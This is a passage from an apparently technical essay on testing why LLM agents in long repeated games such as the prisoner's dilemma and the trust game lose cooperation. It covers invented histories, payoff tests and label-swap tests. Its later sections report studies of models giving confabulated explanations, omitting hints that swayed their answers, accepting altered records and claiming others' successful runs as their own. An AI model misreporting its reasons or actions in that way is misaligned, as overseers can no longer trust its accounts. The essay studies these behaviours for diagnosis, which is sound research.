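| 60 invented, 20 real | 53.8 | 45.6 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 29.8 |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 65.8 | 70.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
| 75 invented, 5 real | 91.2 | 81.8 | 73.2 | 31.9 | 37.9 |
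| 78 invented, 2 real | 97.4 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 36.3 | 45.4 |
| 2 real rounds only | 50.8 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 28.7 | 37.8 |

With 20 or fewer invented rounds, every model's cooperation rate stayed within 7 points of its rate for a fully real history. With 78 invented rounds, cooperation rose in all five models, by more than 70 points in three but by only about 11 in Mistral-7B. Some of the middle values are very uncertain. For Llama-3.3-70B with 40 real rounds, the standard deviation across the three runs was 35 points.

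Every history except the one in the last row covered 80 rounds, so the recovery must come from the content of the record, not its length. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real rounds alone (last row), so the invented cooperation had an effect beyond removing the record of bad rounds.

Liu and colleagues checked this in the traveler's dilemma by comparing two kinds of invented history, one with only cooperation and one that mixed full cooperation and full defection in roughly the proportions of real play. With two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of moves after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Both histories were artificial and equally long, so neither artificiality nor length explains these gaps. The other three models cooperated at least 94%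 of the time after either history.

These were new runs in which both players saw a flattering record from the start, so they don't show that an agent already locked into defection would recover after one edit at a checkpoint.

### Vulnerability or reciprocity?

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of cooperation to a "cognitive vulnerability to accumulated negative content". On this reading, a long list of past defections leads the model to reason defensively and keeps it from rebuilding trust. The loss of cooperation also lowered the agents' scores. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's average fell from 8.59 points a round when it could see two past rounds to 5.19 when it could see 80.

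Liu and colleagues support this reading by training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation in the Trust Game with 80 visible rounds rose from 34.8% to 100%. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning rather than the move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. They acknowledge that their design reduces but doesn't eliminate the possibility that the model simply learned to cooperate.

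A sound reciprocator would also cooperate in response to the invented histories. In the Trust Game as the paper describes it, if the first player cooperates with probability *p*, the second player expects 10*p* points for cooperating and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) for defecting, so cooperating earns more points whenever *p* is above one half. A second player that sees 78 rounds of cooperation should therefore cooperate even if it cares only about the current round. The first player can gain 10 points by defecting once, but with a 99% chance of another round, it would lose far more if its partner stopped cooperating.

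An agent that copies its own past moves would cooperate too, because the invented rounds show both players cooperating. The experimenter could separate copying from reciprocity by varying the two players' records independently:

| Invented record | Next move of a reciprocator | Next move of an agent that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the agent cooperated | Defect | Cooperate |
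| Only the partner cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both players defected | Defect | Defect |

The record in which only the agent cooperated gives the clearest result. The record in which only the partner cooperated is harder to interpret, because it shows a partner that never retaliates. An agent that keeps defecting after seeing it may be repeating its own earlier moves, or may have noticed that it can exploit the partner for 5 points a round. Sampling only the agent's next move prevents the real partner's later moves from contradicting the invented record.

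### Why a longer future may change nothing

Changing the incentives tests a different link, between an action's effects and the choice to take it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) makes this link part of a causal definition of agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can apply this idea at a checkpoint by changing what the actions do.

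Changing the evidence or incentives can test whether an agent is acting strategically only if the change would alter a good player's choice. In Vending-Bench, removing the daily fee did not raise sales, but the agent had owed the same fee whatever it did, so a good player would have had little reason to act differently without it.

Raising the chance of another round looks like a better choice, because cooperation depends on the future. Let δ be that chance, and suppose the partner never forgives a defection, a strategy known as grim trigger. With the usual points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating forever earns an expected 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

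3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

That calculation assumes that both players are still cooperating. Once both are defecting, the grim trigger player will never cooperate again. The agent then earns 1 point a round by defecting and loses a point each time it cooperates, whether δ is 0.5 or 0.99. If an experimenter raises δ at round 310, a perfect strategist would keep defecting, and so would an agent stuck in a loop.

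The answer changes if the partner is more forgiving. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that returns to cooperation gets 0 points in the next round and 3 in each round after that. This is better than steady defection when 3δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1/(1 − δ), or when δ is above one third. The result of the test therefore depends on what the agent believes about its partner. We would also learn little from raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99, since both values are above the threshold.

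### Responding to the words instead of the payoffs

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models a prisoner's dilemma that Pedro Dal Bó had used with people in 2005. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection 35. If only one player defected, that player got 100 and the other got 10. The same grim trigger calculation gives a threshold of about 0.54 for these payoffs, so a chance of 0.5 is slightly too low to sustain cooperation and a chance of 0.75 is high enough. The table gives cooperation rates in percent:

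| | Exactly one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Average of six models | 16.2 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

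People cooperated more when δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models on average did not. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to whether the game may continue, but not to how likely that is. This doesn't follow for DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected. Defecting is a sound choice at any δ for a player that expects its partner to defect too.

The first two columns are stronger evidence. A game of exactly one round is the same as a game with no chance of a second round, and people treated them almost identically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of moves under one description and in all of them under the other. The incentives were the same, so its behavior followed the wording. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

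*SODE* also changed the wording but not the payoffs. Its agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against simple programs that cooperated with a probability set by both players' last moves. Some programs were generous and others were extortionate, meaning they exploited a cooperative partner. The paper measures strategy sensitivity as the agent's cooperation rate with generous programs minus its rate with extortionate ones.

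The sensitivity of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, rose from 0.53 to 0.80 after a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. The sensitivity of Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The prompt had already told both models to maximize their total score, so the reminder gave them no new information about the incentives. Qwen's reasoning helps explain the effect, because in some rounds it had compared only the expected points for the next move and ignored how its choice might affect the partner later. This suggests that Qwen could plan further ahead but often didn't, which is a weakness present from the start rather than evidence of degradation during the run.

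A higher sensitivity doesn't always mean that an agent follows its incentives better. By the probabilities in the paper, steady cooperation with the most extortionate program earns about 55 points over 30 rounds, while steady defection earns 30. With the most generous program, the totals are 90 and about 69. An agent that always cooperated would therefore score higher with both programs than one that always defected, even though its sensitivity would be zero. The reminder helped Qwen sustain cooperation with the generous programs, which raised its score. Its cooperation with the extortionate ones collapsed with or without the reminder, which probably lowered its score.

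### New payoffs and swapped labels

A better test for an agent in mutual defection is to announce payoffs under which cooperation is best whatever the partner does. The agent's points from now on could be:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 1 |

Cooperation now earns 1 point more in either column. If the agent is trying to earn points and has understood the announcement, it should switch to cooperating at once. It doesn't have to forgive its partner, trust it or predict its next move to do so.

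The experimenter can also leave the payoffs alone and swap the meaning of the action labels. Suppose A has meant "cooperate" and B "defect", and the agent has been choosing B. After the swap, the agent must choose A to keep defecting. An agent that copies the label from its history will choose B again and cooperate by accident, so the experimenter should record both the label and its meaning.

Using both changes, separately and together, distinguishes four kinds of agent:

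| Announcement | Follows the payoffs | Repeats the label B | Defects regardless of payoffs | Switches labels after any announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B | B |
| New payoffs | A | B | B | A |
| Swapped labels | A | B | A | A |
| New payoffs and swapped labels | B | B | A | A |

After the combined announcement, a payoff-driven agent should keep choosing B, which now means "cooperate". Without this test, an agent that switches labels after any important-looking message would appear to be following the payoffs. The experimenter should restore the checkpoint before each announcement and run enough continuations to estimate how often the agent chooses each label.

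An agent that defects regardless of the payoffs may still have a goal. If the new payoffs apply to both players, defecting still lowers the partner's score by a point, so an agent that wanted revenge more than points would keep defecting. The prompt's instruction to maximize the score makes that motive less likely, but the moves alone can't rule it out.

### When a strategist fails and a confused agent passes

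A strategic agent may fail the test because it isn't paying attention. Suppose the agent decided in round 301, for good reasons, to defect for the rest of the game. It might then give little weight to new messages and keep choosing B after every announcement, as an agent that copies its past would. The experimenter can make the change harder to miss by replacing the old payoffs in the rules, so that the context doesn't contain two conflicting versions.

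It also helps to swap the labels at round 250, when the agent was still cooperating, and with a fresh agent. If the agent switches labels correctly in both cases but not at round 310, it probably became less responsive during the run. If it fails every time, the model may be bad at handling rule changes, and its failure at round 310 is weak evidence about what happened in round 301. Even an agent that later became unresponsive could have had a sound reason for its first defection.

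A degraded agent can pass this test if the announcement corrects its error. Suppose the software's summary swapped the options' names, so the agent has been choosing B believing that B means "cooperate". If the experimenter announces that "A, cooperate, now earns 3 or 2 points", the agent learns the right label and switches to A. The switch looks like a response to the new payoffs, but the agent had been defecting by mistake.

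The experimenter can check for this with two versions of the announcement. One gives only the new points for cooperating and defecting, while the other also restates which action A and B each stand for. A payoff-driven agent with an accurate record should switch to A after either version, but an agent with the swapped summary will keep choosing B after the first and switch to A only after the second.

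## Can the agent explain its own moves?

If the names of the options get swapped in an agent's summary, the agent keeps choosing B because it thinks B means "cooperate". When the experimenter asks why it chose B, it may well answer that it is cooperating, which would expose the error. Most answers are harder to use, because a language model can give a plausible reason for almost any move, whether or not that reason influenced the move. The experimenter therefore has to check the answer rather than judge how sensible it sounds.

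The question becomes part of the agent's context, and having to justify ten defections may change how the agent behaves afterwards. The experimenter can avoid this by restoring the checkpoint after round 310, asking the question in a side continuation, recording the answer and discarding that continuation. Repeating this about 20 times helps, because a single answer may contain a slip that the others don't. Asking about an ordinary move at round 250 also helps, because it shows how accurate the agent's explanations were before its behavior changed.

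Scoring an answer takes four steps:

1. Split it into factual claims, a stated goal, and the inference that leads from these to the move.
2. Check each factual claim against the log, and the goal against the prompt.
3. Decide whether the inference makes sense for an agent with that goal and those facts.
4. Turn the answer into a rule, and see whether the rule predicts the agent's earlier moves and its next ones.

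*Position* (2026) applies a standard like the fourth step to a model's written reasoning. It counts the reasoning as faithful (reflecting what drove the answer) if the model's behavior on altered inputs matches the rule the reasoning implies.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose the partner defected in round 300 and cooperated in every other round. After round 310, the agent explains its moves: "My partner defected in rounds 299 and 300. After two defections in a row I can't trust it, so I defect until it has cooperated twice in a row. That protects my total score."

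| Part of the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| The partner defected in round 300 | True |
| The partner defected in round 299 | False |
| The goal is a high total score | Matches the prompt |
| Two defections justify a limited punishment | Reasonable, if both had happened |
| The rule predicts rounds 1 to 300 | Correct in all 300 |
| The rule predicts rounds 301 to 310 | Correct in 2 of 10 |

The agent's rule, combined with its mistaken belief about round 299, explains why it defected in rounds 301 and 302. But the partner cooperated in both rounds, so the agent should have returned to cooperation in round 303. Instead, it defected in rounds 303 through 310.

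The agent's own rule correctly predicts 302 of its 310 moves, or 97%, but "always cooperate" correctly predicts 300. The rounds after the change are a better test. The agent's rule predicts only two of those ten moves, while "repeat your last move" predicts nine.

This explanation fails, but the agent may still have a strategy. By round 303 it could have noticed that its partner doesn't retaliate, and kept defecting to earn 5 points a round while giving a more respectable reason. The false claim about round 299 is more informative, because if it appears in most of the 20 answers, the agent has probably lost or garbled a fact that matters to its decision.

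### Reasons composed afterwards

People can explain their choices confidently and wrongly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they described differences that didn't exist. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving an invented reason without intending to deceive.

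In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected. This is called choice blindness. Wu found the same effect when 50 people compared pairs of AI-written responses. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and people detected 9% of these swaps.

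A language model can also explain a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. After naming an option, the model gave explanations that supported it.

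The same models were reliable when the context contained a real choice. When the prompt stated the secret choice in advance, they assigned it about 99.9% of their answer probability, and when the prompt also supplied a reason, they recovered the reason.

How a game-playing agent explains a move therefore depends on what the software keeps. If the agent reasoned in writing before its move in round 301 and that text is still in the history, the agent can look up its reason. If the history holds only the moves, the agent has to infer a reason from them, as an outside reader would.

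### Does written reasoning mention what decided the answer?

An agent's reasoning can leave out the real cause of a move even when the agent writes it before the move rather than as an excuse afterward. Researchers test this by adding a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

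In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depend on the scoring method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers.

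An agent's thinking text is a better place to look for the reason behind a move than its final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short final answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Reasoning can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A choice between two moves may be easy enough to make without reasoning, so an agent's explanation of that choice deserves more suspicion than its reasoning on a hard math problem.

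### How well do models know themselves?

An explanation would still be useful if it helped someone predict what the agent will do next, but the evidence on this conflicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, self-explanations helped a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. It also reports that the models' own explanations gave an advantage that an outside observer's explanations could not.

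*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. Five predictor models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted no better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the transcript alone. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. This study looked at unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used data such as heart-disease records. An agent that suddenly starts defecting is more like the cases in *Would this change your answer?*.

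*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) challenges some of the evidence that models can observe their own internal states. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so the models may not have needed to observe their internal states at all. In a second test, four open-weight models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal activity when only the prompt had changed.

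The most favorable result they describe comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models then reported those weights accurately. They may have been recalling something stored during training rather than observing their own decision-making, but accurate reports would be good enough for a diagnosis either way. However, an agent that changes after 300 rounds does so because of its context, and this experiment doesn't show that models can report rules they learned from context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' access to their own states mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for some tasks but not reliable.

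### Asking for a plan before the move

An experimenter can rule out after-the-fact excuses by asking the agent for its plan before it moves. In a side continuation from the checkpoint before round 300, the experimenter asks what the agent will do in round 301 if its partner cooperates in round 300, and what it will do if the partner defects. The experimenter then runs the other continuations without the question and compares the agent's moves with its stated plan.

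Suppose the agent's stated plan is to forgive a single defection. If it switches to steady defection in 34 of 40 continuations where the partner defected once, something other than that plan probably produced the switch. The software's new summary would be an obvious possible cause.

The plan must stay out of the context in those 40 continuations, since the agent might otherwise follow it only because it is there. Shkolnikov found that once a model's choice was in the history, the model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of cases. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer if they can see it and take it for their own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Models then changed their answers 33.2% of the time with the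 earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

A sound agent may depart from its plan after learning something new, so only continuations where the plan's conditions were met and nothing else relevant happened should count. A plan that matches the moves is weaker evidence than it seems, because a garbled summary already in the context would have distorted both in the same way.

### Showing the agent a move it didn't make

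The experimenter can also adapt the choice-blindness test by asking the agent why it cooperated in round 305, when the history shows that it defected. An agent that is using its record should point out that it defected. An agent that defends the cooperation instead has shown that it will explain whatever move it is asked about.

Wu ran a version of this with 15 models. Each model chose which of two responses was better and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the models' first answers contained only their choice, with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the claim significantly more often, while six still rejected it almost every time.

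Wu concludes that some models catch the swap by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. Matching text would be enough for diagnosing an agent, since the point is to learn whether it consults its record. A bigger problem is that an agent may defer to the questioner. In a separate condition, Wu described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The experimenter should therefore word the question neutrally and give the same test at round 250.

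Changing the move in the agent's history is a much harder test, because the agent has little to compare the altered record with, whereas a person in Johansson's experiment still had a memory of the chosen face. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own turns that argued against preferences the models consistently expressed, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

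When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked the model only to continue, models almost never mentioned the change, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Agents can also be wrong about which actions were theirs. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 said that most of its own successful runs were not its work.

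An agent that accepts an altered record is therefore behaving normally. To make the test fairer, the experimenter can leave a contradiction for the agent to find, such as a history in which both players cooperated in round 305 but the agent still has its original 5 points, when mutual cooperation earns 3.

### What agents wrote as cooperation fell

The largest collection of reasoning from a long social dilemma comes from Liu and colleagues, whose agents wrote out their thinking before each move. In 378,000 of these texts, the researchers counted words linked to cooperation, such as "trust" and "mutual", and words linked to suspicion, such as "betray" and "risk". The table gives the number per 1,000 words when the agents could see two past rounds and when they could see 80:

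| | Cooperation words, 2 rounds | Cooperation words, 80 rounds | Suspicion words, 2 rounds | Suspicion words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.6 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 37.9 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 30.4 | 28.3 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

All five models used cooperative language less often, but only Llama-4-Scout-17B used suspicious language more often, and the increase was slight. Liu and colleagues infer that agents with long histories consider mutual benefit less, rather than becoming more paranoid.

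But the counts can't show which came first. An agent looking at 80 rounds of defection has less cooperation to write about, whatever the reason for its moves. The word lists are also crude. "Optimal" counts as cooperative even in a sentence saying that defection is optimal, and "mutual defection" counts once toward each list.

The sample texts are more revealing. In round 256 of the trust game, Gemma-3-12B wrote that its partner always defected, so defecting in return would earn 4 points a round. Readers can check that claim, and the inference is sensible, at least for the current round. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B only restated the previous round's moves and payoff, then repeated its own move. This may be a copied pattern or a very short note from an agent that saw no reason to change. Liu and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations, so the examples don't show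 how common either kind is.

### Training on forward-looking reasoning

The 1,751 forward-looking examples on which Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B all came from the public goods game, but with 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose in all four games:

| | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7 points |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 points |
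| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% | 65.2 points |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 points |

The games use different labels for cooperation, so the model probably didn't just memorize a label. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, which could have taught it a general inclination to cooperate that would carry over to the other games just as well. That share may be so high partly because the researchers used "mutual benefit" as one of their keywords to find suitable texts. They could have separated the two explanations by training another copy on cooperative examples that never mention the future.

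### What happens without written reasoning?

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told the agents to give only their move. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in 100% of moves, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first.

That is the most extreme result. The researchers picked out the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, and for GPT-OSS-120B that reduction was only 5 points. Reasoning helped elsewhere. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed in 53% of its moves when it reasoned. Without reasoning it averaged 1.00 point a round, which is what players get when nobody contributes.

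The Llama result counts against the idea that the reasoning merely rationalized moves the agents would have made anyway, since removing it should then have changed little. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the term "necessity" to mean that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. However, both players stopped reasoning at once, so some of the 93-point gap may come from each player responding to the other's cooperation.

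Reasoning can affect an agent's moves and still be bad. Llama-3.3-70B earned 10 points a round without reasoning and much less with it. Steady cooperation without reasoning isn't a sign of strategy either, because an agent that copies a cooperative record would also cooperate steadily. The comparison is evidence that the written reasons are linked to the moves, but not that they followed soundly from the history.

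### Stating a problem and ignoring it

An agent's reasoning can also conflict with its next action. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied coding agents that mention a conflict and then act without resolving it. One agent had to work out a network of causes in which a variable called U had no causes. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the requirement that U have no causes, then reversed the arrows without asking why the algorithm had produced them.

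In the prisoner's dilemma, a clear case of strained coherence would be an agent that writes that it should now return to cooperating, gives no reason against it, and defects. Admitting uncertainty and choosing the best available option doesn't count, nor does trying a different approach after one fails.

Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the pattern in 44 runs by an agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Of the 16 runs Claude flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). The result was weaker in 43 runs using Gemma4-31B, where 9 of the 12 flagged runs failed (75%), compared with 17 of the other 31 (55%). A gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

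They attribute much of the drop to 13 Gemma runs that the detector could not flag because they contained no written reasoning. By their own counts, this seems to explain only a little of the drop. Without those runs, nine of the 18 unflagged runs failed, so the gap grows only from 20 points to 25. They also suggest that the detector may suit Gemma's style less well because it was developed on Qwen's runs.

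No human checked whether the flagged passages showed the pattern. A simple count of words such as "but" and "however" separated failed Qwen runs from successful ones about as well as the detector did, so the flags may partly reflect hard tasks, which give an agent more problems to write about. The flagged passages are still useful because they point to a specific statement and action that an experimenter can examine.

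### Which failures count against strategy?

| Failure | Weight against strategy | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeatedly misstates a fact that its reason depends on | Strong | The question's wording misled it |
| It departs from its own conditional plan | Fairly strong | It learned something the plan didn't cover |
| It states a conflict and acts against its own conclusion | Moderate | It had a reason that it didn't write down |
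| Its stated rule doesn't predict its next moves | Moderate | It is following a different strategy |
| It defends a move it didn't make | Weak to moderate | It is deferring to the questioner |
| It leaves out an influence on its choice | Weak | Models often do this even when they answer well |

Each of these means more if the agent passed the same test at round 250. An agent that could never explain its moves hasn't lost anything, and a strategy can work even if the agent describes it badly.

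Good explanations are weaker evidence, because a degraded agent can give them too. An agent stuck in a loop can read its record, correctly report that its partner defected in round 300, and say that it will keep defecting as punishment. That goal fits the prompt, and the prediction comes true every round. The explanation is stronger evidence if it predicts a change that a habit would not produce, such as a return to cooperation after the partner has cooperated twice, and the agent then makes that change.

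## Does the agent still know what is going on?

An agent that misreports round 299 while explaining why it defected may have forgotten what happened, or it may just be giving a reason that sounds acceptable. The experimenter can help distinguish these by asking only what happened in round 299. This is a belief probe, which is a question to the agent or a measurement of its internal activity that shows what it believes. In the simplest probes, the experimenter asks for facts that they can look up. They can also ask for probabilities and check that they are consistent, or measure the model's internal activity as it chooses a move.

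### Questions with known answers

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) introduced comprehension questions for the prisoner's dilemma in *Nicer Than Humans*. They noted that any sequence of moves could be plausible, so one can't tell from the moves alone whether a model has understood the game.

| Subject | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest and highest payoffs, the allowed actions, the payoff for a given pair of actions |
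| Time | The current round, what a player did in round 5, how many points it got there |
| State | How often a player has cooperated, its total so far |

Fontana and colleagues asked Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 these questions in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. Each time, the questions covered all the earlier rounds. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. With an earlier prompt that didn't state the players' totals, Llama2 did much worse on the state questions, because it had to add up the whole history itself.

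An agent that gives a wrong total at round 310 may therefore have made an arithmetic mistake rather than forgotten a fact. The error may also be irrelevant, since an agent can play tit-for-tat without knowing the score. The most useful questions are about facts the agent's decision depends on, such as which letter means "cooperate" and what the partner did last round.

Researchers have since used such questions mainly to screen models. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used them to choose four models for experiments on how groups of agents settle on a shared word. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had agents play companies racing to develop AI, and required comprehension checks before interpreting any behavior. Its 41 questions covered the rules, the payoffs, the current state and how a move would change it. Models could recall the rules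 well and still be poor at tracking the state or calculating expected payoffs, so a perfect score on the rules is little evidence that a model can do either.

Questions about the rules may now be too easy to be informative. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models 3,600 such questions during ten-round games, and every answer was correct. An experimenter diagnosing a change of behavior needs to ask questions that the agent could get wrong, at both round 250 and round 310.

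### Was the record wrong, or did the agent misread it?

An agent can only report what its context contains. Liu and colleagues' prompt gives the current round number and a limited number of past rounds. An agent that sees only two past rounds can't know in round 310 what happened in round 5, so it should say that it can't tell. The experimenter should therefore score each answer twice, once against the log and once against the agent's context.

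| Answer matches the log? | Answer matches the context? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The record is accurate and the agent can read it |
| No | Yes | The record is wrong, for example because of a garbled summary |
| No | No | The agent misread the record or made something up |
| Yes | No | The agent guessed, or corrected an error in the record |

In the 500-round example, suppose the agent wrongly reports that B means "cooperate". If the summary contains the same error, the agent has read it correctly, and the fault is in the software that wrote the summary. If the summary has the names right, the mistake is the agent's, and correcting the summary won't help.

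Correct answers don't show that the agent uses the facts when it moves. A question about round 300 makes the agent look up round 300, which it may not do when it only has to choose a move.

### Do the agent's beliefs fit together?

The log doesn't record what kind of player the partner is, so the experimenter can't use it to mark the agent's belief about this right or wrong. But the experimenter can ask the agent for a probability and check whether it changes as it should given the evidence.

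Suppose the prompt says that the partner is one of two types. A reciprocator cooperates 95% of the time as long as the agent cooperates, and a random player cooperates 50% of the time. Both types are equally likely at the start. After three cooperations, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reciprocator as

0.5 × 0.95³ / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.87.

It is easier to follow the updates as odds, the probability of a reciprocator divided by the probability of a random player. They start at 1. Each cooperation multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each defection multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. One defection therefore outweighs three cooperations. The table compares the correct probabilities with the reports of two imaginary agents:

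| Partner's latest move | Correct probability of a reciprocator | Agent that updates too little | Incoherent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cooperate | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Cooperate | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cooperate | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Defect | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Cooperate | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The incoherent agent becomes less confident after the second cooperation, ignores the defection, and then loses confidence when the partner cooperates again. No starting belief could justify these responses. The other agent always updates in the right direction but gives each piece of evidence only 30% of its proper weight.

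An agent can start from a different belief and still be coherent. If it starts at 0.80, three cooperations should raise its belief to about 0.96, with the odds still growing by a factor of 1.9 each time. The experimenter should therefore test the updates rather than the levels of belief. The prompt also has to limit the agent to the two types of partner, because an agent that suspects a third, such as one who builds trust in order to betray it, could reasonably grow more suspicious after a cooperation.

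Coherent beliefs can also be false. If a garbled summary lists the partner as defecting in every round, an agent that updates perfectly will become almost certain that it faces a random player.

### Asking again without disturbing the run

As with requests for justification, the experimenter should repeat a belief question from the same checkpoint. Rewording the question also helps, as does reversing it by asking for the probability that the other player is random. If an agent gives 0.87 for a reciprocator and 0.30 for a random player, its answers are inconsistent because they add up to more than 1.

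Huynh and colleagues' experiment shows why it matters to ask an agent the same question more than once. In their game, six players with 40 units each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a known probability that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money. In rounds 1, 5 and 10, the researchers asked one player whether it would earn more on average by contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or by contributing nothing and missing it. The right answer depends only on the risk of catastrophe, so it is the same in all three rounds, but GPT-5.6 Luna's answer changed during 13 of its 30 games.

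A consistent answer doesn't prove that the agent knows what is going on either. Qwen3-235B always answered that contributing nothing paid more. That was true at only one of the three risk levels, so it scored 33%.

Asking an agent what it believes can affect how it plays, just as asking for a justification can. Pham and colleagues cite repeated-game experiments in which a model coordinated better and scored higher when it was asked to predict its opponent's move before acting.

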